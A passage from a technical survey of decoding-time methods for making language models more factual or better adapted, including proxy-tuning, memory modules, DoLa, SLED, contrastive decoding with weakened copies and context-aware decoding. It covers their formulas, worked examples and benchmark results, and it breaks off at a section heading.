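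Increasing $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 2 steadily raised the share of true answers, but informativeness peaked at 0.4. Above that value, the model increasingly declined to answer.

### Adding recent facts to GPT-3.5

Proxy-tuning can also bring in new facts, provided the small model has learned them. The 3,531 news questions in the GPT-3.5 test dated from June 2022 to December 2023, while GPT-3.5's training data reportedly ended in September 2021. Liu and colleagues retrieved ten articles for each question and continued training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on them. This raised the small model's accuracy by 8.8 points, from 28.4% to 37.2%, but proxy-tuning with it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by only 2.3 points.

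These conditions were favourable because the small model had trained on articles chosen for the test questions. Training on a general collection of recent news would be more realistic but might transfer less. Still, the small model was much less accurate than GPT-3.5 both before and after training, so the gain shows that a weak model can pass on what it has just learned without lowering the stronger model's accuracy to its own.

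### The cost of running three models

Proxy-tuning runs three models for every token. Liu and colleagues found that this slowed generation by about 2.4 times for the 13-billion-parameter model and 1.5 times for the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model slowed less because its own computation makes up more of the total. Most of the delay came from running the models one after another. A trial version that ran them in parallel on three graphics processors was about as fast as a directly tuned model on one processor.

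Mitchell and colleagues reduced the delay by having the small tuned model draft a block of tokens, which the large and small base models then check in one run each. If the combined distribution would have produced a different token, the system discards the draft from that point on. This saves time because the small tuned model and the full combination agree on most tokens. With blocks of eight tokens, speed rose from about 6 tokens per second to between 14 and 15, and the output was identical to the slower method's.

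### From nearest neighbours to memory modules

A data store can take the place of the small tuned model. In the nearest-neighbour language model that Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2019, the store has one entry for every position in a text collection. Each entry pairs the model's activation vector at that position with the token that came next. During generation, the system finds the $k$ entries whose vectors are closest to the current one and turns them into a distribution:

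$$p_{\text{store}}(v) \propto \sum_{i:\,v_i = v} e^{-d_i/T}$$

The sum runs over the retrieved entries whose next token is $v$, $d_i$ is an entry's distance from the current vector, and $T$ is a temperature. The system then averages this distribution with the model's own:

$$p_{\text{new}}(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{store}}(v)$$

*Memory Decoder* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a sentence about the launch of HMS Dreadnought as an example. The base model gave the correct year, 1906, a probability of 1.6%, while the nearest neighbours gave it 40.6%. At $\lambda = 0.25$, the weighted average is 11.3%, so the store makes the correct year seven times as likely, though not necessarily the top choice.

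Such stores are large and slow to search. For the smallest GPT-2 model, a store built from about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia takes up nearly 500 gigabytes. *Reference Trustable Decoding* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reduced the size by storing only worked examples of the task, so that 20,480 entries needed 320 megabytes. On multiple-choice tests, it set $\lambda$ to 1, so the stored examples alone determined the answer. The gains were close to those from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights.

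Memory Decoder replaces the store with a small language model. Cao and colleagues first build a store from specialist text and search it once for each position in that text, ignoring exact matches so a passage can't retrieve itself. They then train the small model both to reproduce the resulting distributions and to predict the next token as usual. After that, they no longer need the store. During generation, the small model reads the same text as the large one, and the system averages their predictions with the formula above.

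Cao and colleagues trained modules with half a billion parameters on clinical notes, financial news and refugee rulings. They measured perplexity on text from each field, where lower is better. Adding a module reduced the average perplexity of Qwen2.5 from 7.58 to 3.67 for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 5.85 to 3.46 for the 72-billion-parameter version. Even the half-billion-parameter version reached 4.06 with a module, so a base model 144 times larger made little difference, and the module seems to account for most of the predictive performance on specialist text.

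A Memory Decoder raised GPT-2's average score on nine tests of general language ability from 67.5 to 69.8, while full retraining on Wikipedia text lowered it to 60.8. About three-quarters of the increase came from a single test of whether one sentence follows from another.

On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the module increased the time per token by a factor of 1.28, compared with 1.51 for adding retrieved text to the prompt and 2.17 for nearest-neighbour search. Most of the computation goes into training the module beforehand. Cao and colleagues allowed each module as much computation as one pass of training for a 7-billion-parameter model, although one module can then serve every model with the same vocabulary.

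Lower perplexity does not always bring more correct answers. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) compares two other memory modules attached to the same base model. One lowered perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 9.96 to 7.44 and the other only to 8.66, but the model answered more questions correctly with the second. Cao and colleagues' results for medicine, finance and law therefore show that their modules learned how specialist text usually continues, but are weaker evidence about whether the modules improve factual answers.

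*Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) keeps the same training aim and averaging rule. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) combines several kinds of module. One kind reads the base model's activations, which saves computation but ties the module to that model. Another reads only the tokens, so it does not depend on a particular base model's activations.

### Reusing logits from a few examples

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation*, also use a data store, but a very small one. They build it from questions with verified answers, moving through each answer one token at a time. At every position they store a vector that represents the meaning of the preceding eight tokens, along with the full set of next-token logits that the model gives after reading the question and the correct answer so far. Ten examples produce 313 entries.

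When the model answers a new question, the system compares the last eight tokens with the store and retrieves every entry with a similarity above about 0.7. It averages their logits, giving more weight to closer matches, and adds the result to the model's own:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \lambda \sum_i w_i z_i$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to one. If no entry is similar enough, the logits don't change. Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so this method is the general formula with a favoured source and no subtraction.

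In one example, the model has written "The" and would next write "Yeti". Several tokens have similar scores, and adding the retrieved logits makes the model choose the first token of "coelacanth", the correct answer. Most changes occur when the model is uncertain like this. On TruthfulQA, the method changed 37% of tokens in the quarter of steps where the model was least confident, and almost none in the half where it was most confident.

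Nguyen and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 417 TruthfulQA questions, with another language model as the judge. The product of the truth and informativeness rates rose by 2.2 to 2.3 points for three models and by 5.0 for Gemma 2. Gains on WikiQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, were between one and two points. The nearest-neighbour method changed the TruthfulQA scores by less than a point. Ten examples gave nearly the best results, and using 400 sometimes gave slightly worse results than using fewer.

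Ten examples cannot contain the answers to 417 questions, so the store must be supplying something other than the missing facts. TruthfulQA scores still rose by 0.4 to 3.8 points over greedy decoding with a store built from WikiQA examples, which supports the same conclusion. The method may mostly be reusing the way correct answers begin and proceed. Some of the gain also depends on identical wording. When Nguyen and colleagues removed entries that matched the current text exactly, the gain for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 2.3 points to 0.9.

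The method runs the model only once per token and adds just under five milliseconds for the search. The data store is large for the number of examples it holds, because each entry contains a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A store of 100 TruthfulQA examples took up 12 gigabytes.

### Models with different vocabularies

All of these formulas combine scores for the same token, so the models need a shared vocabulary. If one model treats "Canberra" as a single token and another splits it into "Can" and "berra", their logits don't correspond. To solve this, Cao and colleagues replaced a Memory Decoder's input and output layers and retrained it with a tenth of the original training budget. A module first trained for Qwen2.5 then lowered the average perplexity of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 7.51 to 4.23, although LoRA did better on legal text.

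Hayase and colleagues avoid retraining by making both models predict bytes, the units in which computers store text. An ordinary English letter takes one byte. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 30% and "Canada" 10%, and no other continuation starts with "Can". Once the text contains "Can", the next byte is "b" with probability 75% and "a" with probability 25%. The method adds up the probabilities of all token sequences that fit the text so far, grouped by the byte that comes next. It ignores sequences that the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, would never produce. Every model then has a distribution over the same small set of bytes, and the usual formulas apply.

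They used this to proxy-tune Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models from a different developer. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, while the small tuned model scored 51.9%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy rose from 27.8% to 59.5%, compared with 35.2% for the small tuned model. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the base model barely used its stored knowledge, and a much weaker model's fine-tuning was enough to let it do so. On a test of open-ended instructions, the combined system only matched the small tuned model, at 33.5%.

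Generation is slower because the system has to predict each byte separately. English text averages about 4.5 characters per token, so generation takes several times as many steps. The method also works only with byte-pair encoding, the most common way of building a vocabulary.

### What commercial interfaces allow

Proxy-tuning, retrieved logits and byte-level combination all need scores for the whole vocabulary, which commercial interfaces rarely provide. A program can sample from an average of two models without seeing any probabilities. With $\lambda = 0.25$, it draws each token from the memory module with probability 0.25 and from the main model otherwise. But the interface must still let the program add a token and continue from there.

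A simpler option is to add a fixed bias to chosen logits, which many services let users do. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, list OpenAI, Microsoft Azure and Fireworks AI among the services that document this feature. They tested how much a single bias vector can achieve if it stays the same at every step. To find the vector, they had the model answer many practice questions and counted how often each token appeared in correct answers, giving more weight to appearances to which the model had assigned a low probability. Each token's bias is the logarithm of its smoothed, weighted count.

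For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the bias raised accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 30.3% to 33.1%. LoRA fine-tuning remained stronger overall. The learned bias mostly favoured digits, mathematical formatting and signs that an answer was complete, and it discouraged restating the question. It could not supply a missing fact, because a bias that favours "Canberra" does so whatever the question. The experiments ran on downloaded models, so they don't show what a particular commercial service would permit.

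## Drawing out what the model already knows

Proxy-tuning and data stores bring in information from outside the model. Other methods assume that the model already stores the right answer but does not output it.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) made this assumption measurable. The paper pairs each right answer to a question with each plausible wrong one, and defines the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which some score ranks the right answer higher. Scores based on the output probabilities measure external knowledge, and scores based on the internal activations measure internal knowledge. A model has hidden knowledge if the activations rank answers better than any score based on its output probabilities. Suppose a question has one right answer and four plausible wrong ones. If the output probabilities put the right answer above two of the four, the model's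 external knowledge is 50%. If a classifier that reads the activations puts it above all four, its internal knowledge is 100%. For 9% of the questions in the study, a classifier gave the top rank to a right answer that the model never wrote in 1,000 attempts.

Such a classifier has to be trained on answers labeled right or wrong. DoLa and similar methods try to draw out stored knowledge without those labels, usually by comparing the model's final prediction with predictions from its earlier layers or from a deliberately weakened copy.

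### How DoLa works

DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) subtracts an early layer's prediction from the last layer's. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, DoLa can turn the vector after any layer $n$ into a next-token distribution, $q_n$, just as the model does after its last layer.

For each new token, DoLa works as follows:

1. It reads a distribution off each candidate layer. Chuang and colleagues divide the layers into two to four ranges, use practice questions to choose one range per task, and consider only the even-numbered layers in it.
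2. It picks the layer whose distribution differs most from the last layer's.
3. It applies the plausibility cutoff to the last layer's distribution, with $\tau = 0.1$.
4. It gives each remaining token the score $\log q_{\text{last}}(v) - \log q_{\text{early}}(v)$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax.
5. When the model writes text, it also lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Without this repetition penalty, DoLa tends to repeat sentences in long chains of reasoning.

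The measure in step 2 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$\text{JSD}(q, r) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(r \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(q + r)$$

Suppose the text is "The capital of Washington State is". The last layer gives Seattle a probability of 0.45 and Olympia 0.35, so greedy decoding would write "Seattle". One candidate layer gives them 0.50 and 0.05, and a later candidate gives them 0.47 and 0.25. If we treat all other tokens as one, the candidates' divergences from the last layer are 0.089 and 0.008, so DoLa uses the first candidate. The cutoff is 0.045, and we assume no third token reaches it. Seattle's ratio of late to early probability is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9, and Olympia's is 0.35/0.05, or 7. Rescaling these ratios to sum to one gives Olympia 89% and Seattle 11%.

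DoLa is the ratio-only version of contrastive decoding with an early layer in place of the small model, so it gives the highest score to the eligible token whose probability grows by the largest factor from that layer to the final one.

Chuang and colleagues expected this to favour facts because of a pattern they saw in LLaMA-7B. When the model named the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for the name "Wole Soyinka" and the year 1986 were still changing in the top layers, while its predictions for words like "was" and for phrases copied from the question had settled by the middle layers. In a larger sample of text, the layer whose predictions differed most from the last layer's was among the top ten of 32 for 58% of the tokens in names of people, places and the like, but only 22% of other tokens.

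### The original results

Chuang and colleagues tested the four original LLaMA models on TruthfulQA's written answers. The table gives the percentages before and after adding DoLa.

| Model | True | Informative | True and informative | "I have no comment" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 96.3 → 98.3 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 93.6 → 94.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
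| LLaMA-33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 69.0 → 92.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 84.5 → 94.7 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 |

The combined score rose by 12 to 17 points at every size, but for different reasons. In the 7-billion-parameter model, true answers mostly replaced false ones. In the 33-billion-parameter model, the share of false answers rose from 37.5% to 43.6%, and the combined score improved because the model stopped declining to answer. When asked about the effects of red shoes, it had replied "I have no comment"; with DoLa it wrote that red shoes make it harder to hide. At 65 billion parameters, only about four of the 14 points came from fewer false answers. DoLa still corrected some individual errors, such as the date on which the Declaration of Independence was signed, which it changed from July 4 to August 2, 1776.

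On school mathematics problems (GSM8K), DoLa slightly lowered the smallest model's accuracy, from 10.8% to 10.5%, and raised the largest model's from 51.2% to 54.0%. It also lowered the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, on the news articles in FACTOR, a test of picking the factually correct continuation of a passage from four options. Accuracy there dropped from 41.0% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Chuang and colleagues suggest that small models store too little knowledge for their layers to differ usefully.

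The multiple-choice gains on TruthfulQA were partly due to the scoring. Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax on this test because the results were higher without it. For LLaMA-7B, the share of probability on true answers (MC2) rose from 40.6% to 63.8% without the softmax, but only to 52.2% with it. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) explain that adding up raw scores over many tokens can unfairly favor or penalize longer answers. They put the softmax back and tested ten models. The early models Llama 1 and Pythia improved clearly. The other eight hardly changed or got worse, and the MC1 accuracy of Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%.

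### Do facts surface late?

DoLa favours a true answer over a plausible error if the true answer's probability rises in the late layers while the error's is already high earlier on and changes little. The true answer's probability then grows by the larger factor, so subtracting an earlier layer's log-probabilities from the final layer's favours it.

The first premise fails when the right answer reaches its final probability in an early layer. Suppose both the early and the last layer give Paris a probability of 0.60 as the capital of France, while Lyon rises from 0.03 to 0.10. Both tokens pass the cutoff of 0.06. The ratio is 1 for Paris and 3.3 for Lyon, so DoLa changes a right answer into a wrong one. It can avoid this only if its candidate layers include one from before Paris became likely, or if the last layer gives Paris a probability high enough for the cutoff to remove Lyon.

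The second premise fails when a misconception also emerges in the later layers. A model asked what happens if you smash a mirror has to recall the superstition from its training much as it would recall a fact. Suppose the probability of "seven" (years of bad luck) rises from 0.01 in an earlier layer to 0.50 in the final one, while that of "nothing" rises from 0.02 to 0.40. DoLa scores the words by these increases, which are 50-fold and 20-fold, so it doubles the odds of the superstition over the truth from 1.25 to 2.5. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct misinformation learned in training, and TruthfulQA consists largely of questions that invite such misinformation.

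Da Silva and colleagues measured the probabilities of right and wrong TruthfulQA answers at every layer. Both were low at first and began to rise sharply at the same layer. Layers before that point contain little information about which answer is true. *PruneCD* (2025) measured entropy, or how evenly probability is spread across all tokens, and found an average of 11.75 for the early distributions, compared with 1.37 for the full model. Subtracting a perfectly flat distribution lowers every token's score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. If the early distribution is nearly flat, any change in order comes from small differences between tiny probabilities.

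The early layers of the original LLaMA models must have differed in how informative they were, though. When Chuang and colleagues picked the early layer at random, FACTOR accuracy fell below that of ordinary decoding for the three larger models, whereas picking it by divergence raised accuracy. DoLa's premises may therefore hold much better for some models than for others.

### Choosing the layer by attention

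Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, keep DoLa's subtraction but change how it picks the layer to subtract. Each attention head in a layer spreads a total weight of one over the earlier tokens, and averaging these weights across heads gives one attention pattern per layer. The authors tried three rules: pick the layer whose pattern diverges most from the last layer's, the one with the most widely spread attention, or the one with the most concentrated attention.

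For LLaMA-7B, the concentrated-attention rule raised MC3, the share of true answers ranked above every false one, from DoLa's 30.5% to 36.5%, but lowered MC1 from 34.6% to 33.4%. For Mistral-7B, all three rules came within 0.2 points of DoLa on every TruthfulQA score. In the two largest LLaMA models, the rules for the widest and the most concentrated attention gave similar results despite using opposite criteria, which makes it doubtful that either rule finds the layer where facts emerge.

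Their analysis also shows that DoLa's choice of layer varies little. In LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, DoLa picked layer 16, the shallowest layer it was allowed to use, more than 80% of the time, while the concentrated-attention rule spread its choices over layers 22 to 30. Chuang and colleagues had already found that one fixed layer, chosen with practice questions, usually did slightly better than the token-by-token choice on TruthfulQA and FACTOR. But the best fixed layer changed with the data. It was layer 10 for one sample of a set of mathematics problems and layer 2 for another sample of the same set.

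Sakai and colleagues used only multiple-choice tests, so their results do not show whether the rules improve written answers.

### Using all the layers

Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024), in *SLED*, point out that DoLa does worse when it can choose from all the layers than from only half of them, which suggests that the most divergent layer is not always the best one to subtract. Their method, Self Logits Evolution Decoding (SLED), compares the last layer with every earlier one and combines the results.

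SLED treats the layers as if they were successive stages of training. If $v$ were the correct next token, training would push layer $n$'s logits in the direction $e_v - q_n$, where $e_v$ is the distribution that gives $v$ a probability of one. The logits actually move by $z_{\text{last}} - z_n$ between layer $n$ and the last layer. SLED scores each leading token by how closely these two directions agree:

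$$s_n(v) = \max\big(0,\ \cos(z_{\text{last}} - z_n,\ e_v - q_n)\big)^2$$

It adds up each token's scores over all the early layers and rescales the totals so that they sum to one. This gives an estimate $m(v)$ of what the model "knows", which SLED uses to adjust the final logits:

$$z_{\text{new}}(v) = z_{\text{last}}(v) + \lambda\,[m(v) - p(v)]$$

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of British Columbia, which is Victoria, though Vancouver is better known. The last layer gives Vancouver a probability of 0.55 and Victoria 0.35, while the estimate $m$ gives them 0.20 and 0.60. At $\lambda = 1$, Vancouver's logit falls by 0.35 and Victoria's rises by 0.25. Vancouver's logit was 0.45 higher before the change, so Victoria's is now 0.15 higher. SLED can't change any leading token's logit by more than $\lambda$, whereas DoLa's ratio has no upper limit. SLED is therefore less likely to promote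 an odd token, but at a moderate $\lambda$ it also can't correct a confident error.

The comparison with training assumes that predictions move towards the truth from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues checked this on 200 true statements and found that, in three Llama 2 models, the last layer predicted the text better than any earlier layer. But because they tested only true statements, their result doesn't show whether predictions also move towards the truth when the model is about to write a false one.

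Google's own account of SLED, *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), explains the method differently, as a weighted average of the layers' predictions. In its example, someone buys six toys at 10 tokens each with a 10% discount. After "6 x 10", the last layer favours "=", which is the usual pattern but leaves out the discount. Many intermediate layers favour another "x", which leads to "6 x 10 x 0.9 = 54". Here the last layer overrides the right token from the intermediate layers, the reverse of DoLa's premise. SLED's formula allows for both cases, because a token scores well if its logit rises more than the others' on the way to the last layer, and higher still if layer $n$ already gave it a high probability.

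SLED outperformed DoLa on Llama 2 base models. With SLED, the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose from 24.0% to 52.9% at 7 billion parameters and from 18.5% to 43.7% at 70 billion. DoLa reached 32.3% and 32.1%, respectively. Most of SLED's gain in the larger model again came from fewer refusals, since the share of true answers rose by only four points. Scores on school mathematics improved by at most one point.

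The comparison put DoLa at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues let it choose from all the layers, which they knew weakened it, and turned off its repetition penalty in the reasoning tests. Under these conditions, DoLa reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 56.3% to 43.4%. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025), by a separate team, reports SLED results on Llama 2 consistent with the original ones. The team consulted SLED's developers and tuned the settings for each model. In one failure they describe, the model was asked whether the comedian Josh Blue could take part in the Paralympics. It correctly wrote that the games are for athletes with disabilities but wrongly concluded, with both SLED and greedy decoding, that he could not.

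Rashtchian and Juan report that SLED takes about 4% more time than DoLa. The increase over greedy decoding is larger. Zhang and colleagues found that SLED added at least 29% to the time per token for the 7-billion-parameter model and 67% for the 70-billion-parameter one.

### Subtracting a deliberately worsened copy

An early layer may differ from the last one in many ways unrelated to truth. Induce-then-contrast decoding instead fine-tunes a copy of the model on false answers and subtracts the copy's predictions from the original's. Subtraction requires the copy to assign right answers a lower probability than the original does, and this training makes that more likely, at least for the kinds of error in the training data.

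In tests by Guo and colleagues, using 10,000 false answers raised a Llama 2 chat model's average across three TruthfulQA multiple-choice scores from 40.1 to 50.5. Their own method, DHI (Diverse Hallucination Induction), scored 2.7 points higher without a collection of false answers. They had GPT-4o turn short correct answers into full sentences and mark the words that state the fact. During fine-tuning, they gave those words much less weight than the rest of the sentence. They describe this as a penalty on correct words, but the loss function they print only shrinks the usual reward, to 5% in the best setting. They also stopped later words from attending to the marked ones, so that an error mid-sentence wouldn't disturb the rest.

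Most of the improvement came from using an error-prone copy, since the method still averaged 51.4 without the modified loss. The gains were also smaller when the model wrote text. On FActScore, which checks every factual claim in short biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 63.8% to 66.3% with induce-then-contrast decoding and to 68.1% with DHI. The model wrote biographies for only about four in ten people and declined the rest. For this test, Guo and colleagues trained the error-prone copy on biographies into which ChatGPT had inserted false information, so its training text was the same kind as the test's.

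Other methods weaken a copy of the model without training it. *HICD* (2025) disperses the copy's attention. *DeCoRe* switches off the attention heads thought to retrieve facts. *PruneCD* skips eight middle layers but keeps the final layers, which sharpen the prediction, so the copy's output isn't flat like an early layer's. Such a copy shows which tokens depend on the damaged part of the model, but a well-learned misconception may depend on that part as much as a fact does.

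### Penalising unstable middle layers

*Listen to the Layers* (Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues, 2026) presents the Confusion and Consistency Aware decoder (CoCoA, an abbreviation also used for an unrelated decoding method). The decoder relies on the idea that a model's activations change less from layer to layer when the model recalls a fact than when it makes something up. It does not subtract one prediction from another.

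The decoder writes greedily until more than one token passes a plausibility cutoff. At that point the model writes a short continuation, or span, from each eligible token. For every span $S$, the decoder averages the activation vectors of its tokens at each layer in the middle third of the model. The disagreement $D(S)$ is the average of one minus the cosine similarity between successive layers. The main version of the method chooses the span with the highest value of

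$$\log p(S)\,[1 + \lambda D(S)]$$

Since $\log p(S)$ is negative, disagreement lowers the score, especially for unlikely spans. Suppose one span has a log-probability of −2.0 and a disagreement of 0.3, and another has −2.1 and 0.1. At $\lambda = 1$ their scores are −2.6 and −2.31, so the decoder chooses the second span even though the first is more likely.

DoLa favours tokens whose predicted probability grows between an earlier layer and the last, while this decoder penalises spans whose activations change across the middle layers. The two ideas can both be right because they measure different quantities. But neither late growth nor stability is a direct sign of truth, and a model's activations might be as stable for a familiar misconception as for a fact.

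With Llama 3.1 at 8 billion parameters, the product of the truth and informativeness rates on TruthfulQA rose from 37.8% to 50.2%. Subbalakshmi and colleagues also ran the decoder with $\lambda = 0$, which keeps the choice between spans but removes the penalty. The share of true answers still rose from 66.0% to 76.3%, partly because refusals rose from 13.5% to 23.3%. Adding the penalty raised true answers to 80.0% and informativeness from 55.4% to 62.8%. The larger Qwen 2.5 models did not show the same gains. At 14 billion parameters the product fell from 42.7% to 40.2%, as refusals rose from 22.5% to 37.3%, and at 32 billion it barely changed.

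## Choosing between the model's memory and a supplied text

Retrieval systems add documents to a prompt so that a model can answer from newer or more specialised information than its weights hold. The model may still answer from memory. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave LLaMA a text listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, then asked how many the country had won. It answered "Two", which had been right until December 2022. ("Three" is still right today, because Argentina lost the 2026 final to Spain, as Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) mention in *Memory vs. Context*.)

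### Context-aware decoding

Shi and colleagues' remedy, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice for every token, once with the supplied text in the prompt and once without it. Both runs continue from the same partial answer. The new logits are

$$z_{\text{new}} = (1+\lambda)\,z_{\text{with}} - \lambda\,z_{\text{without}}$$

In the general formula, the prediction made with the supplied text is both the original and the favoured source. The prediction made without the text represents the model's memory and is the disfavoured source.

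Suppose that LLaMA gives "two" a probability of 0.55 and "three" 0.35 when it has the text, and 0.85 and 0.05 when it doesn't. Greedy decoding writes "two" in both cases. But the text makes "three" seven times as likely and "two" about a third less likely, and context-aware decoding amplifies that change. The share of the two tokens' combined probability that goes to "three" is 39% at $\lambda = 0$, about 68% at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 87% at $\lambda = 1$. "Three" overtakes "two" once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.19.

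The main test was NQ-Swap, a set of real questions in which a random name replaces the right answer in the supporting documents, and the model scores a point for giving the replacement. At $\lambda = 1$, LLaMA-30B's exact-match score rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. The model became more faithful to the documents and therefore less truthful, since the documents are false. With the original documents, its score rose from 23.8% to 34.0%, so it had been underusing accurate texts too.

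FLAN-T5-11B, an instruction-tuned model, was already much better at reading documents. Context-aware decoding raised its NQ-Swap score from 73.0% to 77.1% but lowered its score on the ordinary questions from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to FLAN-T5 having been trained on those questions.

Later tests found much larger drops. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) reports that context-aware decoding at $\lambda = 1$ cut the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's accuracy on TriviaQA from 85.7% to 40.2%, even though the supplied texts supported the right answers.

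The likely cause is the "obvious blindness" that Chang and colleagues found when subtracting a small model. Adding the text may not make an answer the model already knows more likely, so subtraction does not raise that answer's score. Lee, Park and Lim (2026) give an example in *Two Views, Two Strengths*. Llama 3.1 was asked what year the US hockey team won the Olympics, and the passage named 1960 and 1980. The model answered "1960" with ordinary sampling and "not provided" with context-aware decoding.

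### Adjusting the push at each token

A fixed strength therefore works well on question sets where the text always contradicts the model's memory, but does harm where the two agree. Real question sets include both cases, so later methods set the strength separately for each token.

AdaCAD sets $\lambda$ to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions with and without the text. Measured in bits, the divergence ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. In the World Cup example, it is 0.11 if we treat all other tokens as one. Changing the answer to "three" requires a $\lambda$ of 0.19, so AdaCAD still answers "two".

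The same caution applies to the results for Llama 3. The table gives exact-match accuracy (%) for the 8-billion-parameter base model, with the supplied text always in the prompt.

| Decoding | NQ-Swap | TriviaQA | Average of six tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 47.8 | 85.7 | 60.4 |
| Context-aware, λ = 1 | 77.9 | 40.2 | 49.1 |
| AdaCAD | 62.3 | 82.5 | 62.5 |
| Confidence- and Context-Aware | 79.2 | 90.4 | 71.7 |

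AdaCAD avoids most of the loss on TriviaQA but keeps only about half of the gain on NQ-Swap. In summaries, the divergence tends to be low at the start, where the model writes generic words whether or not it has the source document. Wang, Prasad and colleagues therefore kept $\lambda$ at 0.3 or above for long texts.

**Confidence- and Context-Aware decoding.** The last row of the table comes from Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*. Their decoder combines three signals: the divergence between the two distributions, how much the text reduces the model's uncertainty, and the gap between the two likeliest tokens when the model has the text. From these it computes a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and blends the predictions:

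$$\log p_{\text{new}} = w \log p_{\text{with}} + (1-w)\log p_{\text{without}} - \log Z$$

This is context-aware decoding with $\lambda = w - 1$, a strength between −1 and 0. It can move the prediction back towards memory but never further towards the text than ordinary decoding does. If the model's top token is "two" both with and without the text, every such blend also ranks "two" first.

That makes the NQ-Swap score puzzling, because it is 31 points above greedy decoding with the same text. The printed equation for $w$ also contradicts the paper's description, because it makes $w$ fall rather than rise as conflict grows. The code that produced the scores may therefore differ from the equations.

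**No-Worse decoding.** Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, focus on questions that the model answers correctly without help and then gets wrong after reading a text that adds nothing useful. Their decoder, published in April 2026, mostly switches between the two predictions instead of mixing them. At each token it does the following:

1. If the divergence is at most 0.3 and the without-text prediction has a clear favourite (at least 0.30 ahead of the runner-up), it uses the without-text logits unchanged.
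2. Otherwise, if the with-text favourite leads by at least 0.05, it uses the with-text logits unchanged.
3. In the remaining cases it falls back on a method that mixes the two, by default the Confidence- and Context-Aware decoder.

The third step handled only 1% to 2% of tokens. In a small test, removing it hardly changed the results, so most of the benefit came from choosing one prediction or the other.

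In one example, the question was when the United States normalised relations with China. The model had the correct date, January 1, 1979, in memory, but the supplied passage mentioned an announcement in 1978. The passage led ordinary decoding and three mixing methods to give the wrong year, while the No-Worse decoder still gave the right one.

Despite its name, the No-Worse decoder can do worse than the model without the passage. It is sure to reproduce the model's unaided answer only if step 1 applies at every token. On 100 questions with deliberately misleading passages, Llama 3.1 got 50% right without the passage, 29% with it and 31% with the No-Worse decoder. Tao and Agrawal tuned the thresholds on the same controlled questions they used to evaluate that model, so some of its results may be optimistic.

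**Factorized contrastive decoding.** Lee and colleagues' method, from November 2026, changes what the decoder subtracts. They point out that removing a passage usually also removes the instruction to use it. They separate the two by running the model on the full prompt and on two altered versions. One tells the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, and the other keeps the instruction but substitutes a passage from an unrelated question. With $\ell$ for the log-probability under the full prompt, each token's score is

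$$s = \ell + \lambda_I\,(\ell - \ell_{\text{opposite instruction}}) + \lambda_P\,(\ell - \ell_{\text{other passage}})$$

Suppose that in the World Cup example, the model assigns "three" a probability of 0.10 and "two" 0.80 under the opposite instruction, and 0.05 and 0.85 with the unrelated passage, the same as with no text. With the strengths Lee and colleagues chose, $\lambda_I = 1$ and $\lambda_P = 0.5$, "three" gets 91% of the two tokens' combined probability.

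They amplify the instruction more strongly because it matters mainly when the passage and the model's memory disagree. If both support "1960", telling the model to ignore the passage changes little, so there is little to amplify. Across six models, the effect of the instruction was 59% smaller for passages that agreed with memory than for passages that contradicted it, while the effect of the passage itself was only 31% smaller.

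On passages that contradicted what the models had learned, the new method scored 7.2 points higher than ordinary sampling, while context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points and AdaCAD 3.2. On ordinary passages, the new method gained 0.8 points and AdaCAD 0.1, but context-aware decoding lost 2.1. Averaged over the two groups, the No-Worse decoder scored 3.8 points below the new method and barely above ordinary sampling. The new method runs the model three times for every token, which made generation about three times as slow as ordinary sampling.

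### CK-PLUG

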